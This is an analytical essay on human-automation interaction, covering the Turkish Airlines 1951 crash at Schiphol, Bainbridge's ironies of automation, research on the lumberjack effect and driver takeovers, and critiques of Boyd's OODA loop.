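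### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). Dekker wrote the *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951* (2009), so he has a stake in how people read this accident.

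The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. Soon after takeoff the left one began to give false readings. During the approach it showed −8 feet, an impossible height, but did not flag an error. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had reported a fault. The autopilot in use was the right-hand one, which took the correct height from the right altimeter, so the autothrottle and autopilot were using different heights.

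The first officer, who was new to the airline, was flying while the captain instructed and a third pilot observed. False landing-gear warnings sounded several times during the descent. The captain remarked "radio altimeter" after one of them, and the observer later mentioned the altimeter failure too. But none of the pilots' manuals explained that the left altimeter fed the autothrottle. The right autopilot was engaged, so the crew had good reason to think a fault in the left altimeter didn't matter.

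Air traffic control lined the aircraft up close to the runway at 2,000 feet, which put it above the glide path, the sloping line that leads down to the runway. The crew had to descend steeply and slow down to reach it. As they began, the autothrottle switched to a mode called "retard flare", which normally engages below 27 feet, just before touchdown. The autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays.

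The crew expected idle power during a steep, slowing descent, so for about 75 seconds the wrong mode looked much the same as the right one. To catch the error, the pilots would have had to notice that the engines did not speed up again when they should have, and people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen.

The aircraft slowed to its chosen approach speed of 144 knots at a height of about 750 feet and kept slowing. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path, which reduced the speed further. At 126 knots the box around the airspeed figure turned amber and began to flash. By then the captain and first officer were working through the landing checklist late, and the observer was passing a message to the cabin crew. According to the Board, the vertical airspeed scale on modern displays is harder to read at a glance than the old round dial.

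At 460 feet, 24 seconds after the speed dropped below 144 knots, the control column began to shake to warn of a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The first officer began pushing the thrust levers forward within a second. The captain then took over the controls, and the first officer apparently let go. About a second later, the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it, but nobody moved the levers forward again for several seconds. They reached full power nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled at between 400 and 450 feet, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude.

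The Board also faulted the crew. Their approach was still unstable at 1,000 feet, so the airline's rules required a go-around. They failed to watch their speed. Simulator tests showed that full power immediately after the warning would have saved the aircraft. The pilots could have overridden the autothrottle by holding the levers firmly, so it could undo their action only once they let go.

Even so, the accident fits the authority view better than the speed view. The autothrottle had simply kept the engines at idle for more than a minute, and the first officer's reactions were excellent once the control column shook. The delay came earlier, when three qualified pilots failed to see that the engines were idling for the wrong reason.

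### One general risk or many separate faults?

An engineer might reply that the problem lay in the altimeter and can be solved there. Dekker and Woods complain that such replies follow each accident. Some people find a basic design error that standard engineering could have prevented, others find an escape route that the crew should have taken, and both conclude that nothing more general needs to change. Designers told Woods and Sarter much the same in the 1990s, when they usually defended a system by saying that it had "performed as designed".

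The Amsterdam crash offers evidence for both sides. Boeing had already developed software that compared the two altimeters and allowed retard mode only if they agreed to within 20 feet. New aircraft had it from 2006, and it might well have prevented this crash, but some 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not run it. Investigators tested the various versions of the control software and found that even the comparison could not always prevent the unwanted mode. Some versions also used heights that the altimeter had correctly marked as unusable.

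In 2004, Boeing had considered two earlier cases in which the same mode had come on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, it decided that safety was not at risk, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in, which they usually did. In 2008, when this family of aircraft flew about eight million hours, Boeing received only two reports of the mode coming on by mistake. But the Board found that crews reported only a fraction of their altimeter problems, so the low number of reports was weak evidence that the fault was rare.

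Dekker and Woods want designers to assume from the start that strong automation will sometimes be wrong. They ask companies to treat its misbehaviour, whatever the cause, as a top-level failure in risk analysis, testing and safety approval. They also want the term "the automation" to cover the sensors, alerts and means of supervision. If it covers only the control software, engineers can say after a crash that the automation worked. For the 737-800, designers following this approach would have asked what the crew would see if the autothrottle cut the power too early for any reason, and how the crew would restore it. The Board's recommendation that Boeing and regulators assess an audible low-speed warning follows the same logic, since such a warning would work without anyone knowing which part had failed.

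This seems right. Fixing the altimeter removes one cause of autothrottle errors, while a good warning also covers causes nobody has anticipated. But Dekker and Woods are optimistic to call the solution "straightforward". Each new alarm competes for attention in the busy minutes they worry about, and a machine with less authority is less able to save the crew from the crew's mistakes. They leave the details of better design to other publications. To argue that the benefits justify the cost, they cite the 737 MAX deaths and the losses of the trading firm Knight Capital, but they don't estimate how many accidents their methods would prevent or how much the methods would cost.

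### What the view predicts

If machine authority and poor feedback cause operators to lose control, even quick operators will lose it when they cannot see what the machine is doing, redirect it or override it. Operators cannot react to a change until they detect it. A lack of feedback therefore lengthens t(observe), the observation time in the loop described earlier, and practice at the other stages won't shorten it.

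A machine can overpower an operator who sees everything it does if it moves a control further than the operator can move it back. Suppose the machine repeatedly moves a control by five units and then pauses, and the operator can wind back only three units during each pause, even by starting at once. After four rounds, the control is eight units from where the operator wants it. Halving the operator's reaction time would not help, because even an immediate start recovers only three units, but halving the machine's movement to two and a half units would let the operator keep up.

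Slowing the machine's decisions should therefore help little if it keeps the same authority and remains as hard to understand. A clearer display, an easier way to redirect the machine, or a limit on how far it can move the controls should help a great deal, even if it decides as fast as before.

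## The view that automation leaves operators unprepared to take over

A pilot may have a clear display, a working override and enough time, and still fly badly when the automation disengages. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation itself is part of the cause, because automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder for the operator.

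### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mostly about industrial plants. She observed that designers who distrust operators try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. These tasks seldom make up a sensible job. They usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought only someone already in control could take over properly.

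One reason is lack of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few actions, and the readings settle smoothly, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes them swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when. In the equation for late corrections, the operator's gain k then no longer suits the delay d. A veteran who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner, unable to tell whether a swinging reading shows a fault or the effect of the last correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary control.

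Operators' knowledge of a plant fades too if they rarely use it. People learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. In 1983 many of the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and she worried that they were relying on skills their successors would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. An operator already in control remembers the readings and has also worked out what they imply and what action will probably be needed next. This understanding takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from a machine within seconds has to act with much less understanding of the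 plant's current state.

Monitoring is no easier. Experiments since 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the automation no longer can.

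She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. In her view, only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She ended with the irony that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

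Bainbridge ran no experiment for this short paper, and some of the evidence she cited counts against her view. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning in more depth when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think. Automation can evidently leave an operator better prepared if it removes work at the right moment.

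### Four weaknesses and their signs

"Unprepared" covers several different weaknesses, which would look different to someone watching a takeover.

| Weakness | What the operator lacks | How it shows in a takeover | When it should be worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing vigilance | Sustained attention to a display where little happens | Notices the problem late, then responds normally | After a long, quiet watch |
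| Complacency | The habit of checking automation that has always worked | Doesn't look, or accepts wrong advice | After a long run without failures, even early in a shift |
| Lost situation awareness | An up-to-date understanding of events | Hears the alarm, but is slow to work out what is happening or gets it wrong | When the machine has been making the decisions |
| Decayed skill | Recent practice in control or diagnosis | Knows what is wrong, but corrects clumsily or forgets how to find the cause | After months or years with little hands-on work |

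Failing vigilance and complacency lengthen t(observe) in the operator's loop, while lost situation awareness lengthens t(orient) and t(decide). Decayed skill can slow any stage, and it also makes the correction itself worse. Several of these problems can occur together, for example when an autopilot suddenly disconnects, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

If the problem is vigilance, complacency or lost situation awareness, someone who has been steering by hand should handle the same fault more easily than someone who has been supervising. The speed and authority views give no particular reason to expect this, since the machine is equally fast and strong in both cases. Decayed skill would not produce this difference either, because a pilot who seldom flies by hand will be rusty even if already doing so when the fault occurs.

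Researchers can detect poor attention or lost situation awareness in an experiment that lasts an afternoon, but they can't measure what happens to skills over ten years, particularly if the participants learned the task that morning.

### A navigation task that suddenly became manual

Endsley and Kiris tested the effect of losing situation awareness in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a navigation task under five conditions. In one, they made every decision unaided. In the other four, an expert system (a program that draws conclusions from stored rules) either recommended a route, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or decided everything itself. The expert system then failed, and participants had to choose for themselves.

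People who relied on the automated system took longer to decide after it failed, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. These problems were worst under full automation and milder among people who had kept some part in the decisions. Participants under full automation could still report basic facts about the situation, but they understood less of what those facts meant.

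Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Participants had the information in front of them but hadn't had to use it. This fits Bainbridge's point that operators keep in mind conclusions they have formed by using the readings. Decayed skill is an unlikely explanation, because the participants were students who had only just learned the task. However, the experiment measured a delay in choosing a route, and a few extra seconds may or may not matter in a real vehicle.

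### The lumberjack effect

If a low degree of automation (DOA) reduces the operator's understanding, a higher degree may reduce it further. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the name with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". As the degree of automation rises, work should go better and feel easier while the automation functions, but performance should suffer more when it fails.

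Wickens and Onnasch tested the idea with two other researchers in 2014, in a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of 18 experiments. Because the experiments used very different machines, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom, rather than placing them all on one scale. The ranking took into account how independently the automation acted, how many stages of the task it covered, and how late those stages came, so automating the choice of an action ranked above automating the gathering of data.

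These rules can't rank a system that analyses all the data by itself against one that offers a few weak suggestions about what to do, because the first is more independent but the second works at a later stage. None of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

The researchers then ranked the results in each experiment. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank, and otherwise they tied. To see whether the two sets of ranks went together, they used a measure called Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time. When no two conditions have the same degree of automation, it is

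τ = (C − D) / √[N × (N − t)]

N is the number of pairs of conditions, C the number in which the more automated condition scored higher, D the number in which it scored lower, and t the number of ties. Endsley and Kiris's five conditions make ten pairs. After the failure, the more automated condition did worse in seven pairs and tied in the other three, so τ = −7 / √(10 × 7), or about −0.84. τ would be +1 if every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 if every increase harmed it.

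The averages across the experiments were as follows:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a side task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these results go in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit in normal operation is the most secure finding, and the others are less so. After a breakdown, more automation made things worse in five experiments, made little or no difference in three and improved them in one. The researchers also tested only for effects in the direction they expected, which makes statistical significance easier to reach, and the result for situation awareness barely reached it. Their measure of situation awareness also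 mixed in some kinds of error, such as following wrong advice, which they counted as evidence of lost awareness.

Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which people were half a second slower after every increase in automation could score −1, just like one in which they were a minute slower.

The researchers found an apparent threshold between automation that helps people understand a situation and automation that chooses what to do. Among the six experiments that crossed this threshold, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured it. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, which agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, and advised designers to leave operators some part in decisions if takeovers matter. The threshold is a promising idea, but there is little evidence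 for it so far.

At least one experiment contradicts the general pattern. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), more automation went with better situation awareness (τ = +0.60) and, oddly, with higher workload (+0.80). More automation made almost no difference after a breakdown. Awareness may have improved because people who have less to do can spend the spare time looking around, though whether they do may depend on what else competes for their attention.

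### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that any of this applied to trained people doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. More automation improved normal performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two.

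This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it doesn't show that professionals are unaffected. Only one of the four studies, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Two of the others could easily have missed a real difference because one had only six participants and the other had three per condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had doubts about the ranking method and levels of automation in general. They reported that several airlines had dropped rigid levels from their policies because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

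Their own experience at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, had pushed them the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, went back over four simulator studies of nuclear plant operation:

- In a 1998 study, a panel of experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting by counting how often, and for how long, automatic devices were active. Depending on the formula, almost any classification was possible, and none matched the experts'.
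- In a 2002 study in France, automating the plant's written procedures made normal work more efficient but had no effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, so this was a weak test of professional crews.
- In a second study that year, licensed operators worked with four degrees of procedure automation.
- In a 2009 study, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

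The 1998 result is a bigger problem for designers who want to label a whole control room than for the meta-analysis, which only ranked versions of the same system against one another. Most of the later debate concerns the second 2002 study, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

Eight licensed crews ran a routine test of a system of pressure relief valves, following procedures on a computer. The computer gave no automatic help in one condition and increasing amounts in the other three. In each scenario one relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The researchers then introduced a disturbance that brought the relief system into use, and later an automatic reactor shutdown. The right response each time was to close a separate block valve to stop the plant from losing coolant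 and cooling too fast.

More automation had no detectable effect on how well or how quickly the crews dealt with the fault, or on their workload. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The improvement was large by the usual conventions, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30% of the relevant variation in scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

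### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis had lacked realistic studies of professionals, but argued that this study did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their most basic objection was that the effect concerns people whose automation breaks down or makes mistakes, whereas in this study a valve failed and the software guiding the crews still worked. Good software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a higher degree of automation might help them more.

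In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson responded that narrow definitions of failure exclude much of what goes wrong in practice, using three aviation events as examples. The Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam supports their argument. An altimeter failed, the autothrottle followed its program, and the crew still had to rescue the aircraft. In the nuclear study, the automation also left the crew with a problem, but it stopped openly instead of continuing to give confident wrong advice. The result is therefore evidence about automation that stops because the equipment under it has failed, but we can learn little from it about automation that misleads people without warning.

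Wickens and colleagues had a stronger objection to the finding on situation awareness. At the end of each scenario, operators had rated how important various measurements were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew had also had time to work out what had happened before they were questioned. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. That is true, and it weakens the meta-analysis, but it doesn't make their own measure any better. The reported improvement in awareness is therefore poor evidence against the lumberjack effect.

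The objection that eight crews were too few is now much weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They calculated that they had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, though they could have missed a smaller one.

As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, the study didn't measure performance in normal conditions either. It therefore couldn't show a trade-off between performance in normal conditions and performance during faults. This matters less for the question of takeovers, since a study can test whether more automation harms people's response to a fault without measuring how much it helps when nothing is wrong.

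The crews' opinions did fit the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation increased, they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance hadn't changed. Although people can dislike unfamiliar software that does them no harm, the complaints deserve some attention. Experienced operators may also notice that they are keeping up only with extra effort, which would leave them with less capacity to handle harder conditions.

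Another weakness is that every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios. By the second or third, a fault could hardly have surprised them, and the problem Bainbridge described mainly concerns operators who aren't expecting one. The task didn't become trivial, though, since crews continued to differ in whether and when they closed the block valve.

Studies of professionals have also produced mixed results. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested expert participants in a complex railway control simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and found support for some of the laboratory results.

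The lumberjack effect has therefore held up in fairly simple tasks, mostly with students, but nobody has shown that it holds for professional crews in general. The null result in Norway is less of a problem for Bainbridge than for the simple rule that the more automation there is, the worse operators perform when it fails. Licensed nuclear operators work in teams and rehearse failures in simulators, which is much what she recommended. If such crews cope well, their training may be the reason. To test this, researchers could compare crews who have practised recently with crews who haven't, using the same automation.

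### Drivers who stop watching the road

If Bainbridge was right, car drivers should be even less prepared to take over than pilots or nuclear operators, because they get far less training. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may stop watching while the system is on, but must take over when the car signals.

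*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared ordinary driving with driving under level 2 automation. The studies had 1,482 participants, and 19 took place on real roads. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do other things, such as using a phone, but their mental workload was no different on average.

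The workload result complicates the popular idea that drivers stop paying attention because supervising is too easy. The average may hide opposite effects, because some studies found that partial automation lowered workload while another found that it raised it, possibly because watching a machine for a long time is tiring. The findings on glances and side tasks support the part of Bainbridge's argument about attention. But these studies compared two ways of driving and didn't measure what happened when drivers had to take over. They show that drivers put themselves in a worse position to respond, but not how much worse their responses are.

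In a typical takeover experiment, the participant sits in a simulated self-driving car, often with a game or a phone as a distraction. When the car reaches something it can't handle, such as a blocked lane, it sounds an alert. Researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake, usually a few seconds.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, drivers took over sooner on average when:

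- the situation was more urgent
- they weren't holding a device
- they weren't doing a side task that needed their eyes
- they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment
- the alert used sound or vibration, rather than a visual signal alone or no signal

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although older drivers might be expected to be reliably slower if it depended mainly on reaction speed. The drivers' activity beforehand and their previous experience of takeovers seem to have mattered more, which favours the unpreparedness view over the simplest version of the speed view. The benefit of sound and vibration alerts fits the authority view just as well, since they give drivers better feedback.

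These times are hard to interpret because urgency affects how quickly drivers take over. A driver who takes six seconds when ten are available might have managed in three. The measurements therefore reflect both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they feel they need to, and the meta-analysis recommends that future research separate ability from motivation.

Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread. Suppose, for illustration, that the spread (the standard deviation) is always half the average. If holding a phone raises the average from three seconds to six, a driver two standard deviations slower than average goes from six seconds to twelve. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the average driver travels an extra 90 metres before responding, and the slow driver an extra 180. A safe design has to allow for the slow driver, so the average is a poor guide to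 how much warning people need.

Drivers can take over quickly but badly. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies of level 2 and level 3 cars and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking or acceleration, sharper sideways movement and less steady lane-keeping. Urgency probably explains some of this, because a driver with an obstacle close ahead must act both quickly and sharply. Some drivers may also grab the wheel before they understand what is in front of them, as would be expected if they had lost situation awareness. Researchers who measured only the time to the first movement of the wheel would count such a response as a success.

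The type of distraction also matters. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies side tasks by the demands they make on vision, hearing, movement and thought. A driver on a difficult phone call can still see the road but may not be thinking about it, while a driver holding a sandwich may understand the traffic and only need to free a hand.

Giving drivers more warning has limited benefits, because drivers with a longer warning feel less pressure and tend to take longer to respond, which wastes some of the extra time. People also respond faster after one takeover, so an experimenter can properly surprise each participant only once. On the road, a driver may go months without a takeover, and how they handle the first one may matter most.

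## Objections to the OODA loop and to treating automation as an opponent

Military writers doubt that Boyd's OODA loop accurately describes even human decisions, and some automation researchers doubt that it makes sense to treat a machine as a rival. Saying that automation "gets inside" an operator's OODA loop implies that the two are in a race. But a driver who takes over too late from a self-driving car hasn't lost a race with it, because the car was handing control back.

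### Observing and acting at the same time

Jim Storr, a British Army officer, argues that there is no OODA loop. Osinga (2005), in *Science, Strategy and War*, quotes his example of an army division, which apparently takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 hours to carry it out. If a division went through the four stages in order, each loop would therefore take at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concludes that armies observe, orient and act continuously, and make decisions only occasionally.

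Suppose the enemy moves six hours into the 24 hours of execution. A division that followed the circle strictly would not observe again for another 18 hours and would then plan for 12 more, so it would begin to respond 30 hours after the enemy's move. A real headquarters would notice the move during its own operation. If it could amend the plan in two hours, it would respond 15 times sooner.

This affects how we should calculate T, the time for one trip round the loop. T should end when the action starts to take effect, not when it finishes, because the operator's information goes out of date only until then. The difference is trivial for a pilot who needs one second to move a control. But if a power station takes several hours to shut down, counting the whole shutdown would make its operators look hours behind events even though they are watching every minute.

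Storr also disputes that the loop describes air combat, where it originated. In *The Human Face of War*, he writes that the biographies of fighter aces "show almost no trace of iterative behaviour in combat". In his view, aces succeeded through rapid, decisive action and a largely intuitive grasp of the situation. Beakley, drawing on experience of combat flying, replies in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* that all four stages occur, but almost simultaneously in a fight lasting seconds. On this account, pilots get most of their orientation from training and the rest from seeing the enemy.

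Beakley thinks the stages are easier to see when the aircraft are badly matched. In one example, an A-7 attack aircraft is protecting a bombing raid from missile batteries when a faster MiG-21 approaches from below. The A-7 can escape with a violent rolling reversal that leaves the two aircraft pointing in opposite directions. But the pilot wants to come out of the reversal heading for the sea, where a pilot who ejects can be rescued, and leaving exposes the raid to the missiles.

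The A-7 pilot clearly has to orient and decide, but a single escape isn't a repeated cycle, and Storr's complaint was that aces don't repeat a cycle. Beakley also mentions that most pilots shot down over Vietnam never saw who shot them. Those pilots never started a loop, so they can't have lost by completing it too slowly. The same is true of a crew that doesn't know its automation has changed mode.

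### What Boyd meant by a loop

Osinga answers Storr in the introduction to Boyd's transcribed briefings. Brown and Osinga explain that Boyd thought of an army as many loops, one for each unit at each level. Small units complete their loops quickly, within the slower loops of the headquarters above them, so a division can start to react long before its own staff have completed a loop.

In *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards (2020) accepts most of Storr's argument but says it doesn't apply to Boyd's own model. Richards, who worked with Boyd on some drafts of the 1995 diagram, agrees that a simple circle is a poor model of how organisations behave in a conflict. In Boyd's diagram, most actions should flow straight from orientation, with no separate decision. Richards adds that deciding slowly can be an advantage. Insurgents often slow the tempo on purpose, and a 1995 paper on car design found that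 a company can finish a car sooner by making sure it never has to revisit a decision. In *Boyd's OODA "Loop"*, Richards says that the loop isn't a model of decision making.

Boyd seems to have outgrown the four-step circle, so it is only half right to say that he never meant one. He never drew it, but Richards concedes that he described one informally to his audiences for about 20 years. According to Richards's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was still presenting the stages as a linear sequence in 1989. On one of his slides, he recommends "repeatedly rolling-thru O-O-D-A loops". His defenders disagree about speed. Richards says that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for the side with the faster loop, while Osinga says that he frequently suggested this, though he cared about other things too.

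Armed forces adopted the OODA loop. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised "OODA-loop dominance" over future opponents, meaning that US forces would go through the four stages much faster. From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compared the slower side to a chess player allowed one move for every two by the opponent. According to the same article, Boyd's final version has had little influence. Storr was therefore criticising an idea that soldiers used, even if Boyd had revised it.

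Armed Forces Journal's *perspectives looped back in* proposes a compromise in which the steps begin in order but can overlap. This suits machines, whose stages often do overlap. It also keeps the most important part of the argument about speed, since a response to a particular event can still come too late.

Critics also doubt that lessons from air combat apply to whole campaigns, as the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* acknowledges. That objection matters less in the study of cockpits, where it is riskier to treat a machine like a human enemy.

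### What would prove the loop wrong?

In *Flying Camelot* (2021), the historian Michael Hankins complains that the OODA loop is so vague that both its defenders and its attackers can find what they want in it. He sees it as one of many ways to describe how people learn and decide every day, and thinks it is neither incorrect nor especially profound.

Rao (2018), in *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, is harsher, comparing the loop to the alchemists' elements and to Freud's id, ego and superego. He argues that such ideas can be suggestive, but that people turned them into systems before doing the empirical work, and that anyone who relies on them will make gross errors. Rao has met people who force every situation into the diagram's boxes, and others who pore over Boyd's cryptic sayings for guidance. Software companies sometimes treat the stages as slots in a timetable.

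Rao prefers to use the loop as a notation. Each drawing shows one decision maker in one condition, separates orientation from the other stages, and includes only the arrows along which significant information flows. A drawing of a traditional washing machine needs only "decide" and "act", because the machine runs its program without checking the clothes. Rao admits that even as a notation, the loop is rarely as helpful as people expect.

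Only some of the claims that supporters make for the OODA loop can be tested. People take in information, interpret it, choose and act almost by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. The claim that they finish each stage before starting the next can be tested, and Storr's divisions are a counterexample. The claim that the faster side wins should be testable too, but Boyd's followers sometimes define "faster" in a way that protects the claim from refutation.

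Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, does this in a 2015 note that Richards published on the same website as *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. In Spinney's example, side A spends months convincing side B that an attack will come in the wrong place. B has the faster loop, so when A strikes, B rushes in the wrong direction sooner. Spinney says Boyd would still have credited A with the "quicker" loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of events. Richards applies an equally broad standard. He says anyone who reduces an opponent to confusion, panic and collapse is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws it. By that standard, the winner of a lopsided fight will nearly always have been inside the loser's loop.

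Spinney's real-life parallel is D-Day, when the Allies tricked the Germans into expecting the main landing at Calais. Larry Kummer, another writer on the site, sees little evidence that the deception meaningfully affected German deployments. He puts more weight on Hitler's bizarre command structure, which kept the generals waiting until the afternoon for permission to move their tanks. A follower of Boyd could describe either explanation as the Allies getting inside the German loop, so the loop doesn't help us choose between them.

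Accident investigators could make the same mistake. If we say that the machine got inside the crew's loop whenever a crew lost control, we have only redescribed the accident. To explain it, we need to measure the crew's response time and the machine's cycle time separately from the outcome. The speed view can be tested this way. If slowing the machine down doesn't help operators keep control, the view is wrong, even though we could still draw an OODA loop for everyone involved.

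The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that the loop was never meant as a theory. Blaha calls it a conceptual or descriptive model, not a detailed account of a process. Similarly, Richards's *Boyd's OODA "Loop," Really Final Edition* (2020) treats it as a sketch of how people use the responses they already have, invent new uses for them during conflict, and develop new responses beforehand, mainly through training, which Bainbridge also discusses.

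This defence is reasonable, but it limits the OODA loop to description. An investigator can use a descriptive aid as a reminder to ask what the pilot saw and how the pilot understood it, but not as an explanation of why the pilot lost control. Anyone who says that automation wins because its OODA loop is faster needs other evidence.

### Loops with more parts

Researchers in military command and control raise a more practical objection, that the loop leaves out much of what they need to analyse or build a command system. Blaha describes several of their revisions to the loop.

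Brehmer's DOODA loop (2005), short for "dynamic OODA", combines Boyd's loop with a model of dynamic decisions to include delays. It also describes command by the functions someone has to perform, such as making sense of events and planning. Delays can come after a decision as well as before it. For example, an operator might order a correction of ten units to a machine that takes four seconds to respond. After two seconds the operator sees no change and orders another ten. Both corrections eventually take effect, and the machine overshoots by ten units. Showing this in a diagram of the loop requires marking the delay on each arrow, which a simple circle of four words leaves out.

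Rousseau and Breton's M-OODA loop (2004) replaces the four stages with modules for gathering data, understanding the situation, selecting an action and implementing it. Each module has a process, a state and a control. If the task is to find an aircraft's height, the process might be to read two altimeters, the state would be the current estimate, and the control might be a rule about when to trust that estimate. Boeing's software for comparing altimeters contained a rule of this kind. Specifying these parts lets programmers build software agents for command tasks and gives engineers specific places to look for a fault.

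Bryant (2006) thought that adding parts to Boyd's loop would not be enough, so he proposed replacing it with CECA (critique, explore, compare and adapt). Boyd's diagram begins with observation, whereas CECA centers on a conceptual model, which is roughly how the operation should unfold, alongside a model of the present situation. People critique these models to find out what they need to know, explore to get that information, and compare it with the conceptual model. If the two don't match, they adapt.

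Bryant's CECA loop is the most useful of these revisions for understanding automation surprises. The Turkish Airlines crew near Amsterdam saw the idle engines they expected, so they had no reason to look further. A crew using CECA would have asked what they would see if their understanding of the situation were wrong. One answer was that the engines would stay at idle when the aircraft reached its approach speed, so they would have known to check the engines at that point.

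Osinga could fairly answer that Boyd had thought of this too, since Boyd wanted people to keep checking their beliefs against events and revise them in time. Bryant's version turns that general advice into a definite step, but extra detail also makes a model harder to use. Rao already finds the usual drawing of the OODA loop overloaded with arrows.

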